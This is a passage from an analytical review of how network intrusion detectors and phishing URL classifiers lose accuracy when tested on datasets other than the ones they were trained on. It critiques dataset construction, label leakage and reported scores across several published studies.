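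### Two recordings, four datasets

Cantone and colleagues used the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's 2017 and 2018 recordings, each in two versions. One version is the flow table that the institute published. The other contains features recomputed from the original packets with Rosay and colleagues' corrected software. The corrected 2017 dataset already existed, and Cantone and colleagues built the 2018 one. They left out two days of infiltration attacks because they doubted the labels, and kept a random 10 million of the 47 million benign flows.

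They trained four kinds of classifier to separate attacks from benign traffic: a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost, and linear discriminant analysis, which can only separate the two classes with a single flat boundary. The same-dataset tests used a random 80/20 split. In the cross-dataset tests, they trained each model on all of one year's data and tested it on all of the other year's, with both years in the same version. The table gives the MCC.

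| Trained on | Tested on | Linear | Decision tree | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, published | Same dataset | 0.649 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| 2017, published | 2018, published | 0.326 | 0.308 | 0.260 | 0.357 |
| 2018, published | Same dataset | 0.765 | 0.963 | 0.965 | 0.965 |
| 2018, published | 2017, published | 0.393 | 0.355 | 0.444 | 0.418 |
| 2017, corrected | Same dataset | 0.941 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
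| 2017, corrected | 2018, corrected | −0.153 | 0.086 | 0.093 | 0.102 |
| 2018, corrected | Same dataset | 0.913 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| 2018, corrected | 2017, corrected | 0.604 | 0.012 | 0.383 | 0.403 |

The average is 0.946 for the same-dataset tests and 0.294 for the cross-dataset tests. (The published 0.294 counts the one negative score as if it were positive. With the correct sign, the average is 0.274.)

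The models in Cantone and colleagues' cross-dataset tests had an average ROC AUC of 0.70, so they still tended to score attacks above benign flows. The paper's description of the results as largely no better than chance is therefore slightly too harsh. But most of the models were of little use at the thresholds set for them. Those trained on the corrected 2017 data and tested on the corrected 2018 data had F1 scores between 0.10 and 0.17, while flagging every flow would have scored 0.42.

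The corrected datasets transferred worse than the published ones, with an average MCC of 0.19 against 0.36. This is surprising, since correcting the data helped so much when Campos held out whole campaigns. The published versions may have transferred better because they share errors. CICFlowMeter split off the same kind of meaningless leftover flows in both years, so a model that learned to recognize them in one dataset could also recognize them in the other. Cantone and colleagues didn't test this.

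The linear model scored lowest when trained and tested on the same dataset, but it had the best single cross-dataset result, 0.604. Cantone and colleagues suggest that a simpler model overfits less. That may be true, but these results aren't good evidence that simple models transfer better. With the training and test datasets swapped, the linear model scored −0.153, which is worse than guessing. Its average across all four pairings was 0.29, about the same as the random forest (0.30) and XGBoost (0.32).

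### Attack by attack

A single label for all attacks hides large differences between them, so Cantone and colleagues also trained separate models for 12 attack types, with ten benign flows for every attack flow. They ran each experiment three times and reported the best run, so these scores somewhat overstate typical performance.

Seven attack types sometimes transferred: Hulk, GoldenEye, Slowloris, floods from the tool LOIC, password guessing over SSH, password guessing against file servers, and botnet traffic. Even for these, only 40 of the 112 combinations of classifier and pairing had an MCC above 0.5. No combination did for the slow HTTP attack, infiltration or the three web attacks. Infiltration and the web attacks were hard to detect even on the network used for training, because there were so few examples, but the slow HTTP attack was easy to detect there.

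Detection of some attacks transferred in only one direction. Models trained on password guessing against file servers in the published 2017 data also detected it in the 2018 data. Models trained on the 2018 data did well on that data but scored below 0.01 on the 2017 data. Cantone and colleagues think that an attack in one dataset may cover only part of the range it covers in the other. This fits the corrected data, where the 2017 guessing flows form several clusters and the 2018 flows fall almost on a single point, so a model trained only on the 2018 flows misses most of the 2017 range.

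The LOIC floods don't fit this explanation. The 2018 data varies less, with every flow having a mean packet length of exactly 140.571429 bytes, while the 2017 flows fall into three clusters. Yet the model trained on the corrected 2018 data transferred almost perfectly. The difference more likely comes from which feature each model relied on. The feature-selection method ranked mean packet length first for 2017 and the count of FIN flags (which close a connection) first for 2018. Packet length depends on LOIC's configuration, which had changed by 2018. The FIN count took one value in the 2018 attack flows and only two in the 2017 ones, so a rule based on it was more likely to transfer.

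Slowloris was the only attack that looked similar in both years. Its score fell by 39% on average between same-dataset and cross-dataset tests, compared with 84% for the other attacks. This is probably because Slowloris has to hold connections open to work, so its flows look much the same whoever runs it.

### One feature is often enough

Cantone and colleagues also measured how few features a model needs to do well on the network it was trained on. They ranked the 77 features with a method that favors features related to the label and avoids redundant ones, then trained models on the top 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20.

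With a single feature, same-dataset tests averaged an MCC of 0.697 and an accuracy of 91.2%, though labelling every flow benign would be 73% to 83% accurate, depending on the dataset. With four features or fewer, 34 of 64 experiments passed an MCC of 0.85. Across all feature counts, the MCC averaged 0.839 in same-dataset tests and 0.149 in cross-dataset tests. The best cross-dataset result used only three to five features in 11 of 16 cases, which fits Campos's finding that shallower trees did better on unseen campaigns.

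The attack data has very little variety. The corrected 2018 dataset contains 105,550 flows of the slow HTTP attack, but only 56 are distinct even when compared on all features, so each appears nearly 1,900 times on average.

Near-identical attack flows are easy to fit because many different rules can separate them from benign traffic. Suppose that every attack flow in a training set has seven packets, a mean packet length of 140.57 bytes and one FIN flag, and that hardly any benign flow has any of these values. A rule based on any one of these features will be nearly perfect and will also pass a random-split test. Perhaps only one of the three rules would still work after the attacker changes a setting, and there is no way to tell which from the data. Adding another 100,000 copies of the same flow wouldn't help, since every copy fits all three rules. A large dataset of this kind can therefore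 contain less information about an attack than a few dozen flows from different tools and configurations.

### A new network or just a new campaign?

If the attack data is this repetitive, a detector might fail on another network simply because the attacks there are new runs. Campos tested the same kinds of model on held-out campaigns within a dataset and on the other year's data, so the two results can be compared to check this. The table shows F1 for separating attacks from benign traffic. The held-out column gives the best result from four tree depths.

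| Tested on | Model | Trained on other campaigns in the same dataset | Trained on the other year's dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | Random forest | 0.519 | 0.459 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | XGBoost | 0.596 | 0.274 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Random forest | 0.767 | 0.776 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | XGBoost | 0.580 | 0.381 |

Moving to a new network lowered the random forest's score little or not at all beyond the drop from a new campaign. XGBoost's score fell a good deal more. On CIC-IDS2017, where a random split gave 0.997, most of the random forest's loss occurred before the network changed.

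The 0.776 is only slightly above the 0.73 that a detector would score by flagging every flow. That baseline is high because Campos removed most of the benign flows from the 2018 data, which left a test set with 58% attacks. When XGBoost learned to name attack types from the 2018 data and was tested on the 2017 data, its weighted recall was 0.841. Labelling every flow benign would have given 0.80, and XGBoost's balanced accuracy was only 0.286.

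Campos's results also disagree with those of Cantone and colleagues on the same two published datasets. Cantone and colleagues' random forest had an F1 of 0.26 when trained on the 2017 data and tested on the 2018 data. Some of the gap arises because only 17% of the flows in their 2018 data were attacks, but Campos's forest would still have scored about 0.62 with that mix. The rest must come from differences in data preparation and model setup. Cantone and colleagues also got better transfer from 2018 to 2017, which they credit to the larger training set, while Campos's random forest and XGBoost both did better from 2017 to 2018. A single cross-dataset score or asymmetry is therefore weaker evidence about the two networks than it seems.

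### Farther from home

The two CIC datasets come from the same institute and share most of their attack tools. Two 2026 studies moved models between datasets from different laboratories or testbeds.

Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*, tested models within and across two datasets, UNSW-NB15 and TON_IoT. A random forest trained and tested on the same dataset reached 95.1% accuracy on UNSW-NB15 and 99.8% on TON_IoT. Its accuracy was 38.1% when it was trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on TON_IoT, and 39.5% the other way round. Logistic regression, a linear model, scored 77.8% when trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on TON_IoT, but it did so by flagging practically every record as an attack, and about 78% of the TON_IoT records in that test were attacks.

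Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, studied models small enough to run on industrial devices. They trained a decision tree and three neural networks, each under 8 KB, on Edge-IIoTset, a testbed dataset with 14 attack types. They then tested the models on Gotham 2025, which covers 104 connected devices, and on WUSTL-IIoT-2021, from an industrial control testbed. The three datasets record different fields, so the researchers reduced them to the same 16 inputs, describing the protocol, the TCP flags and the rough range of the port numbers. F1 was about 0.97 on Edge-IIoTset, between 0.18 and 0.28 on Gotham, and between 0.09 and 0.13 on WUSTL.

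The models received four broad port categories instead of exact port numbers, because exact ports are a known shortcut, but they then relied on the categories. In the decision tree, port categories were the five most important inputs and made up 83% of the total importance. The most important input was whether a record had no destination port. In Edge-IIoTset, 40.5% of attack records had none, compared with 0.42% in Gotham and 0.09% in WUSTL.

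The test sets contain very different shares of attacks, so the headline scores are hard to compare. The next table shows the share of attacks and the share of benign records that each model flagged. The second share is derived from other scores that the studies report. The CIC rows are from Campos, the UNSW-NB15 rows are from Hossain and colleagues, and the Edge-IIoTset rows are from Hakim and colleagues, using the natural mix of classes.

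| Trained on | Tested on | Model | Attacks flagged | Benign flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Random forest | 68% | 11% |
| CIC-IDS2017 | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | XGBoost | 24% | 0.1% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | CIC-IDS2017 | Random forest | 40% | 8% |
| UNSW-NB15 | TON_IoT | Random forest | 38% | 62% |
| TON_IoT | UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 53% | 84% |
| Edge-IIoTset | Gotham | Recurrent neural network | 61% | 34% |
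| Edge-IIoTset | Gotham | Decision tree | 57% | 56% |
| Edge-IIoTset | WUSTL | Decision tree | 98% | 99% |

A model that guesses flags attacks and benign traffic at the same rate, as the decision tree did on Gotham and WUSTL. Some of what XGBoost learned clearly carried over between the CIC datasets. It missed three quarters of the attacks, but nearly all its alarms were correct.

The random forests on UNSW-NB15 and TON_IoT flagged benign records more often than attacks. A model that had only lost its useful information would flag both at about the same rate, so these models must have learned a relation between features and labels that was reversed in the new network. This is the change in P(y | x) described earlier, and an operator couldn't fix it by adjusting the threshold.

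### Detectors that learn only from benign traffic

Anomaly detectors can't memorize attacks, so they might transfer better. Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues tested this on the two published CIC datasets in *Towards Model Generalization for Intrusion Detection* (2022). They trained four detectors on 50,000 benign flows each. Two of them, an autoencoder and a detector based on principal component analysis, raise an alarm when they can't reconstruct a flow well. The third, an isolation forest, looks for flows that are easy to isolate, and the fourth, a one-class support vector machine, looks for flows that fall outside a boundary around normal traffic.

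The four detectors had ROC AUCs between 0.85 and 0.98 when tested on the same dataset they were trained on, and between 0.58 and 0.77 when tested on a different one, an average relative drop of 30%. They all still did better than guessing, but this was an easy version of the task because the institute generated the benign traffic with the same profiles of user behaviour in both years.

The alarm thresholds didn't transfer either. The one-class support vector machine trained on the 2018 data and tested on the 2017 data had the best AUC, 0.77. With the threshold chosen on the 2018 data, though, it flagged essentially every flow, so its accuracy of 73.6% is just the share of attacks in the test set. The isolation forest trained on 2017 and tested on 2018 had too high a threshold and caught only 36% of attacks. Verkerken and colleagues note that a lower threshold would have given a better F1.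 An operator with enough labelled local traffic could therefore recover some of the loss in these tests by choosing a new threshold.

It is unclear whether anomaly detectors transfer better than supervised ones, and I would not count on them to solve the problem. *On Generalisability of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022) tested seven models of both kinds on four datasets and found that the unsupervised ones transferred better overall, although none worked on every dataset. The CIC results suggest the opposite. The anomaly detectors of Verkerken and colleagues had an average cross-dataset AUC of 0.65, while the supervised models of Cantone and colleagues averaged 0.73 on the same two published datasets. The comparison is imperfect because the two teams prepared the data differently. For example, Verkerken and colleagues removed destination ports and duplicate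 flows. Cantone and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Sičić and colleagues in which the average AUC of autoencoders fell from 0.97 to 0.61 across four other datasets.

### Attacks the model has never seen

Another network usually brings attack types that were missing from training. *A False Sense of Security* (2022) studied this problem separately by testing three published detectors for industrial networks on attacks left out of their training data. All three scored high on the usual measures but largely failed to detect the new attacks. The ones they did catch mostly overlapped with attacks they had trained on, so the detectors hadn't learned to recognize attacks more generally.

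Spanos and Kantzavelou (2026) ran a similar experiment on general network detectors in *Evaluating ML-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, and also varied the number of features. They conclude that near-perfect scores lose much of their value when the attacks are new, and propose seven criteria for better evaluation.

Anomaly detectors have an advantage here. In Verkerken and colleagues' same-dataset tests, the autoencoder reliably flagged the Heartbleed attack, which reads a server's memory through a software bug. But there were only 11 Heartbleed flows, and they looked very different from normal traffic.

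Unseen attacks explain part of the drop in the cross-dataset tests too. In the corrected 2017 data of Cantone and colleagues, 36% of the attack flows are port scans, which the 2018 data doesn't contain. In the corrected 2018 data, 29% come from the flooding tool HOIC, which is missing from the 2017 data. A model that transferred perfectly on every shared attack could still miss about a third of the attack flows. The tests on single attack types avoid this problem, but 72 of the 112 combinations for the more transferable attacks still had an MCC below 0.5.

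### What else changes along with the network

These tests suggest that the models learned the training network instead of the attacks, and that inference has good support. Inferring that they would also fail on a real network needs more care, because a cross-dataset test changes more than the network.

Hossain and colleagues used each dataset's full set of features for the same-dataset tests but only the seven shared ones for the cross-dataset tests. They didn't report same-dataset results for those seven alone, so the drop from 95% to 38% reflects both the change of dataset and the smaller feature set. Having fewer features can't explain why the forest did worse than guessing, but it may explain some of the rest of the drop.

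Hakim and colleagues avoided this by using the same 16 inputs everywhere, and still got 0.97 on the home dataset. Their WUSTL test has a different weakness. WUSTL records whole flows without TCP flags, while Edge-IIoTset records single packets, so the researchers filled the flag columns with zeros. Gotham records packets, like Edge-IIoTset, which makes it the fairer test, and it is where the neural networks kept some ability to detect attacks.

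A detector's F1 can also differ between networks because their test sets contain different shares of attacks. Hakim and colleagues report that the decision tree did better on WUSTL than on Gotham in test sets they call balanced (F1 of 0.53 against 0.17), but worse with the natural mix (0.13 against 0.18). They conclude that the choice of evaluation can reverse which network looks harder. But the precision, recall and accuracy they report imply that the "balanced" sets contained about 37% attacks for WUSTL and only 10% for Gotham. The decision tree was close to guessing on both networks, and its F1 rose with the share of attacks.

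Labelling errors in the test data may also explain some of the measured failure. Cantone and colleagues cite an estimate by Liu and colleagues that 6.7% of labels in CIC-IDS2017 and 7.5% in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 are wrong, and that more than 75% of flows are mislabelled for some attacks. Even a perfect detector would score badly on those attacks.

Wrong labels and mismatched features make transfer look worse than it is, but a shared laboratory, shared attack tools and shared benign traffic profiles make it look better than it would be on an unrelated network. The MCC of 0.27, measured on two flawed recordings of simulated traffic, is therefore not an estimate of how a detector would do in an office or a factory. Nobody has run these tests there on the same terms.

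The tests show that a model's score on its own dataset is almost no help in predicting how well it will transfer. Nine of the 16 same-dataset scores reported by Cantone and colleagues were above 0.996. Those nine models scored between 0.01 and 0.40 on the other year's data, and readers could not have predicted from the same-dataset scores which models would do better.

Partial transfer, as with Slowloris, shows that flow records can contain signs of an attack that hold on more than one network, so the failures aren't simply a limit of flow data. But the model may not have learned the attack itself, because both CIC datasets could share a quirk of the institute's setup. Transfer to a dataset from an unrelated laboratory would be better evidence, but those results have been the weakest so far.

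### "Generalization" without another network

Some papers use the word "generalization" for something much easier than transfer to another network. In a section titled "Cross-Dataset Generalization", Islam and Saha compare their accuracy of 99.84% on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 with 95.30% on UNSW-NB15 and describe the result as strong generalization. But they trained separate neural networks for each dataset, with different numbers of layers, and tested each on held-out records from its own dataset. The results show that their training method works on two benchmarks, but they didn't test any of their models on another network.

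The way they prepared the data wouldn't have allowed a clean transfer test anyway. They padded the UNSW-NB15 records with zeros to give both datasets 66 inputs, which made the number of columns match but not their meanings. They also relabelled several UNSW-NB15 attack types, including reconnaissance and software exploits, as distributed denial of service, which in the other dataset means floods of traffic.

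A reader can usually tell whether a study tested transfer by checking whether the same trained model produced the scores on both datasets. Even when transfer isn't required, a method may not work on every dataset it is applied to. Huynh, Hesford and colleagues (2025), in *Expectations Versus Reality*, ran four published detectors on five datasets and found that none was best on all of them. One reached an F1 of 0.99 on a single dataset, but the most consistent of the four averaged only 0.81.

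## Why do phishing URL classifiers fail on someone else's URLs?

In most URL datasets, the phishing links come from one kind of source and the harmless links from another, so a classifier can score very well by learning to tell the sources apart. The differences it relies on may vanish or reverse in another dataset. Much of the problem comes from which harmless links researchers choose.

### Reported links on one side, popular sites on the other

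Phishing links usually come from feeds such as OpenPhish and PhishTank, a public site where users report suspicious links. Harmless links usually come from a ranking of popular websites. The public dataset GramBeddings, for example, has 400,000 links of each kind. *URL2Graph++* (2025) reports that the malicious links came from PhishTank, OpenPhish and similar repositories, and the harmless ones from crawling sites in the Alexa popularity ranking.

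A phishing feed holds the whole link that a victim received, including the path (everything after the domain). A site ranking lists only domains, so unless someone crawls the sites, the benign half of the dataset consists of home pages. For example, one legitimate entry in *PhiUSIIL cleaned*, a copy of the PhiUSIIL dataset, is just `www.southbankmosaics.com`.

A classifier trained on such data could learn that a link with a path is phishing, or that a link without "www" is. Both rules work on the first two links below, which are like those in its training data. The other three are links it would have to classify in a browser.

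| Link | What it is | "Has a path, so phishing" | "Lacks www, so phishing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| `www.southbankmosaics.com` | Legitimate home page | Right | Right |
| `login.mybank-check.example/a/verify.php` | Invented phishing link | Right | Right |
| `google.com` | Legitimate home page | Right | Wrong |
| `shop.example/orders/2291/return` | Invented page for returning a purchase | Wrong | Wrong |
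| `www.mybank-check.example` | Invented phishing site on its own home page | Wrong | Wrong |

The `google.com` row shows a known failure. *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification* notes that a model trained mostly on links starting with "www" classifies the bare `google.com` as phishing. The pipeline works around this by first checking each link against the 10,000 most popular domains and sending only links that don't match to the model.

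Drawing benign URLs from a few trusted sites causes a similar problem. *LegitPhish Dataset* takes its legitimate URLs from reputable sites such as Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, whose addresses follow very regular patterns. A model can learn those patterns without learning anything about phishing.

Some of these differences are easy to measure. *TransURL* (2023) reports that malicious URLs in its public datasets are almost twice as long as benign ones on average. The top-level domain is more revealing, because the same one can suggest a malicious link in one dataset and a benign link in another. The table combines counts from *TransURL* and *PMANet* (2023). The last column, calculated from those counts, gives the chance that a .com link is malicious if half of all links are.

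| Dataset | Benign links on .com | Malicious links on .com | Chance that a .com link is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| GramBeddings | 52.2% | 60.1% | 54% |
| Mendeley (1.56 million URLs) | 62.0% | 72.9% | 54% |
| Kaggle (632,503 URLs) | 77.5% | 50.6% | 40% |

A model trained on GramBeddings learns to treat .com as weak evidence of phishing, while one trained on the Kaggle set learns to treat it as evidence that a URL is harmless. Attackers' habits may differ a little between the two datasets, but the benign URLs differ at least as much, and those depend on where each team collected them.

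### PhiUSIIL, a worked case

Several scores above 99% come from PhiUSIIL, a dataset of 134,850 legitimate and 100,945 phishing URLs. According to Prasad and Chandra (2023) in *PhiUSIIL Phishing URL Dataset*, most of the URLs date from 2023. Some of the dataset's 54 features are calculated from others.

The dataset's URLSimilarityIndex column may give away the label. Its name suggests a score for how closely a URL resembles that of a known legitimate site, and the title of the paper that introduced the dataset also mentions a similarity index. If the list of known sites and the dataset's benign URLs came from the same ranking, every benign URL would match itself and get the top score, which hardly any phishing URL could do.

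The dataset's UCI page doesn't describe this column or give a figure for how well it separates the classes on its own. Anyone with the file can check by fitting a rule to that single column, and a paper that reports 99.9% using all 54 features should include the result. TLDLegitimateProb needs a similar check, because the probability that a top-level domain is legitimate has to be estimated from some collection of URLs. If that collection includes the test URLs, the feature leaks their labels.

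PhiUSIIL would still be easy to classify without the index, however. Emmanuel and Oghie report 99.24% using 16 features of the URL, none of which is the index. The shape of the URLs is enough to separate the two classes almost perfectly, as one would expect if home pages make up much of the benign half.

PhiUSIIL also labels legitimate URLs as 1 and phishing as 0, the reverse of the usual convention, so standard software, which computes precision and recall for class 1, measures them for legitimate URLs. Emmanuel and Oghie report a precision of 98.74%, a recall of 99.95% and an accuracy of 99.24%. Given the dataset's mix of classes, these figures are consistent if recall means the share of legitimate URLs recognized. If it meant the share of phishing caught, accuracy would be 99.43%. Their model therefore probably missed about 340 of the 20,200 phishing links in the test set, or 1.7%, while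 a reader who took the recall to be for phishing would expect about ten.

The *Hybrid* pipeline's URL model was trained on PhiUSIIL and LegitPhish together, and the best model reached 99.82% accuracy on a random split. Combining the datasets added little variety among legitimate URLs. After deduplication, the corpus had about 135,300 of them, barely more than PhiUSIIL has alone, so LegitPhish had contributed some 63,000 phishing links and hardly any legitimate ones.

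The developers seem to have drawn the right conclusion about this score, since their software sets it to zero when a user submits a link for scanning. The verdict then comes from lists of known threats and a separate model that uses information about the host.

### Brand names that appear only in the fakes

A URL's content can mislead a model as much as its shape. In *Toward More Generalized Malicious URL Detection Models*, Tsai, Liow and colleagues (2022) trained three neural networks on ISCX-URL-2016, a public URL collection, and tested them on links that users had submitted to VirusTotal. In a second experiment, they trained on VirusTotal data from 2013–2017 and tested on VirusTotal data from 2018–2019. The table shows ROC AUC, where random guessing scores 50.

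| Model | ISCX, validation | VirusTotal test | 2013–2017, validation | 2018–2019 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URLNet | 99.8 | 67.8 | 98.2 | 69.3 |
| MalConv | 97.8 | 63.5 | 97.8 | 64.1 |
| LSTM | 99.9 | 69.1 | 98.3 | 61.6 |

To find out why, they computed how much each part of a URL contributed to URLNet's verdict. Two of the parts that counted strongly toward a malicious verdict were "facebook" and "apple". Phishing links can contain a brand's name even when the real domain is unrelated, as in `www.facebook.com.https.s1.gvirabi.com/r.php`, where the real domain is `gvirabi.com`. In their data, 89% of the appearances of "facebook" and 97% of those of "apple" were in malicious URLs.

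Most links containing "facebook" on the open web are harmless, but these are missing from the dataset because VirusTotal users submit links that worry them, and few submit links to the real Facebook. The benign examples are therefore mostly suspicious-looking links that turned out to be fine. In the same table of words, 98% of the appearances of "www" are in malicious URLs, so a model trained on this data would learn the opposite of the "www" rule that misclassifies `google.com`.

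Tsai and colleagues use entropy to measure how unevenly a word is split between two classes. If a share p of its appearances are malicious, its entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 for a word that appears equally in both classes and 0 for a word that appears in only one. By this formula, "apple" scores about 0.19. URL data contains far more words near zero than the film reviews they used for comparison. A model can therefore score very high by memorizing words, much as a blocklist would, but many of those words are names that attackers soon abandon.

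They then tried to stop the networks from doing this. During training, a second network tried to guess from the internal representation of each word which class the word usually belonged to, and the main network learned to make that guess fail. AUC on the later data rose from between 62 and 69 to about 90 for all three models, and "facebook" and "apple" became signs of a harmless link. This is good evidence that one-sided words caused much of the failure. The repair was less complete than the AUC suggests, since balanced accuracy reached only 71% to 76%. (The caption for these results describes the ISCX experiment, but the baseline scores match the one split by time, so it's unclear which drop the method repaired.)

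The benign links in the VirusTotal test are harder to tell from phishing links than the average link a person clicks on, because somebody found them suspicious. An AUC between 60% and 70% shows that the models didn't transfer, but it doesn't estimate how well they would work in a browser.

### Two datasets, the same 20 features

Mia and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of changing the dataset from the effect of changing the features, which Hossain and colleagues' test of intrusion detectors could not do. They used two phishing datasets with more than 108,000 unique URLs between them and 20 features in common. XGBoost gave these accuracies:

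| Training and test data | Features | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Each dataset on its own | All | 97.1% and 99.0% |
| Each dataset on its own | 20 shared | 92% and 93% |
| Trained on one, tested on the other | 20 shared | 51% and 59% |
| Both merged | 20 shared | about 91% |

Dropping the other features lowered the score by about five points. Moving to the other dataset lowered it by another 33 to 42 points, leaving the model not far above random guessing. Since the features were the same, they most likely meant different things in the two datasets, as .com does in GramBeddings and the Kaggle set.

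The 91% after merging doesn't show that the model would work on a third source. Three invented collections illustrate why. In each, half the URLs are phishing, and every URL's length is typical of its class. Collection A has benign home-page URLs of about 20 characters and phishing URLs of about 60. Collection B has benign inner-page URLs of about 100 characters and phishing URLs of about 60. Collection C has benign URLs of about 60 characters and phishing URLs of about 25.

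| Trained on | Rule learned | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Accuracy on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Longer than 40 is phishing | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| B | Shorter than 80 is phishing | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| A and B merged | Between 40 and 80 is phishing | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The merged rule fits both of its sources perfectly because the model was trained on examples from each. It is no more informative about phishing than the other two rules. A merged test measures whether one model can learn two collections at once, which it usually can with enough features. To measure transfer, the researchers would need a third collection that they had not used in training.

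### A success that may be the same data twice

Yi, Omotosho and Balogun (2026), in *Phishing URL Detection and Interpretability With Machine Learning*, report much better transfer. They trained three models on 11,430 URLs from Kaggle, half of them phishing, and tested them on two other Kaggle datasets, each containing both phishing and legitimate URLs. Accuracy ranged from 92.1% to 95.4% on the set of 19,431 URLs and from 95.1% to 99.0% on the set of 11,481. They take this as a sign of strong generalization.

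The smaller test set looks a lot like the training set. It has 51 more rows, the same even balance and the same number of features, 87. If it were essentially the same data, the models would have trained on about 80% of it, because Yi and colleagues held out a fifth. The models' error rate on the whole set would then be a weighted average of their error rates on the training and held-out parts. The table compares that average with the actual error rate, using the error counts in the paper.

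| Model | Errors on training part | Errors on held-out fifth | Expected if the data are the same | Errors on the "other" dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 2.36% | 4.20% | 2.73% | 2.74% |
| XGBoost | 4.94% | 4.68% | 4.89% | 4.86% |
| LightGBM | 0.42% | 3.15% | 0.97% | 0.91% |

A match this close for three models is hard to explain by chance, so LightGBM's 99.0% is probably its score on mostly the same URLs it was trained on, posted by a different uploader. The larger dataset may also overlap with the training data. LightGBM caught 98.9% of the phishing URLs there, compared with 96.6% in its own held-out test, and models don't normally do better on data from another source.

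One of these two Kaggle sets is also in the pair that Mia and colleagues used. So transfer to the same dataset can look easy or nearly impossible, depending on whether the training data is closely related to it.

The random forest's most important feature is whether Google has indexed the page. Google doesn't want to list phishing pages, so this feature may partly record another company's judgment of whether a page is phishing, as the similarity index in PhiUSIIL might. It would also help less with an hour-old phishing site, because harmless new sites aren't in the index yet either.

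### Older data or just different data?

Phishing changes over time, so some of the loss may be concept drift. Fernando and Komninos (2026), in *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, took about 10,000 URLs from each of four datasets, dated 2016, 2019, 2021 and 2024. They computed up to 75 features per URL, trained models on one year's URLs and tested them on those from later years. The table shows the share of phishing URLs that a random forest flagged, with the false-positive rate in brackets. The "same year" column comes from cross-validation.

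| Trained on | Same year | 2019 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 86.3% (10.8%) | 56.2% (21.4%) | 65.9% (33.4%) | 56.9% (19.3%) |
| 2019 | 83.1% (14.2%) | | 75.9% (21.5%) | 68.1% (19.7%) |
| 2021 | 78.4% (16.9%) | | | 68.9% (19.7%) |

The 2016 model did as well on 2024 data as on 2019 data, and on the 2021 data it flagged more of both the phishing and the legitimate URLs. If age were the cause, it should have gotten steadily worse. Each year's data comes from a different repository, so the experiment changes the source along with the date.

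A second experiment in the same study suggests that a year or so of ageing within one collection hurts detection less than a change of collection. Fernando and Komninos took three other collections, each spanning one to three years, and trained on the earlier part and tested on the later part. The random forest caught between 93.9% and 96.5% of phishing, with false-positive rates of 3.0% to 6.1%. The features also differed between the two experiments, so this isn't a clean comparison.

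In *A New Dataset and Methodology for Malicious URL Classification*, Schvartzman, Sarussi and colleagues (2025) ran the largest time-ordered test discussed here, using DeepURLBench, their dataset of 22 million URLs from 2020 to 2023. They trained models on URLs that VirusTotal first recorded before September 2022 and tested them only on later ones. URLNet, whose AUC fell to 69.3 in Tsai and colleagues' split by time, reached 98.3 in this test. It was trained on about 18 million URLs, compared with 63,000 in the earlier study, and presumably far fewer words appeared in only one class by chance.

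So time alone doesn't necessarily make performance collapse. But at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of benign links, URLNet caught only 78.0% of the malicious ones, and at 0.1% it caught 52.1%. The best of the other models, a large transformer and an extended version of URLNet, caught at most about 83% and 57% at those two thresholds. All the models also got worse in the months after the training data ended.

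Repeated domains may inflate even these results. Schvartzman and colleagues criticize older datasets in which many URLs share a domain or differ only in their arguments, because a model can memorize the domains. URLNet had limited each domain to 5% of its training data, but 20 domains could still fill it. DeepURLBench removes arguments and repeated URLs, but none of its listed cleaning steps prevents a domain from having pages in both the training and test periods.

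### Pages that were no longer phishing

Many detectors also use the page behind the link, so their training data depends on when that page was crawled. Hosting companies remove phishing pages quickly, and a crawler that arrives late gets an error message or a takedown notice. The link stays on the phishing list, so the dataset labels that page as phishing, and a model that uses page features learns from the wrong page. Models that read only the address are mostly unaffected, because the address is still that of a phishing link.

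*TraceScope* (2026) shows how often phishing links still load after they stop leading to the reported phishing. Its developers drew links from a roughly balanced pool of benign sites and PhishTank entries marked as verified and online. Across 1,000 scheduled runs, they discarded 235 links that still loaded, and so would have passed a simple availability check, but no longer showed the reported phishing. The links had been suspended or taken down, or were shortened links that now led elsewhere. The final evaluation included only 241 phishing links.

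In cloaking, the attacker's server checks the visitor's network address or browser and shows a harmless page to anything that looks like a scanner. *PhishSim* (2022) handled the simplest version by discarding every reported page that redirected to one of the 500 most popular domains. Discarding these pages, along with empty and error pages, reduced about 13,300 collected phishing pages to 9,034, even though the crawler had fetched new reports every three hours. The redirect rule doesn't catch a cloaked site that shows its own harmless page.

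Dalton and colleagues designed the PhreshPhish dataset with these problems in mind. From July 2024 to December 2025, they opened each reported link within minutes in a full Chrome browser, from machines with varied network addresses and browser identities. The phishing reports came from PhishTank, the Anti-Phishing Working Group and the security company Netcraft. Most benign pages came from the browsing records of over six million users of Webroot security software, so the benign URLs include long links to inner pages, which a ranking of domains leaves out.

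The cleaning began with software that removed repeated URLs, missing pages and pages whose titles contained phrases such as "not found" or "forbidden". The software then grouped similar pages, and a person inspected one page from each group and kept or removed that page and its close neighbours together. Dalton and colleagues applied the same procedure to two older datasets, one by Aljofey and colleagues and one called Crawling2024, with about an hour of manual work on each. The rows in the table overlap because a page can fail more than one of the automatic checks.

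| | Aljofey, phishing | Aljofey, benign | Crawling2024, phishing | Crawling2024, benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages at the start | 27,280 | 32,972 | 26,687 | 29,428 |
| Error or similar title | 12,715 | 5,018 | 6,322 | 665 |
| Repeated URL | 2,936 | 129 | 1,069 | 166 |
| Missing page | 1,843 | 1,103 | 1,427 | 103 |
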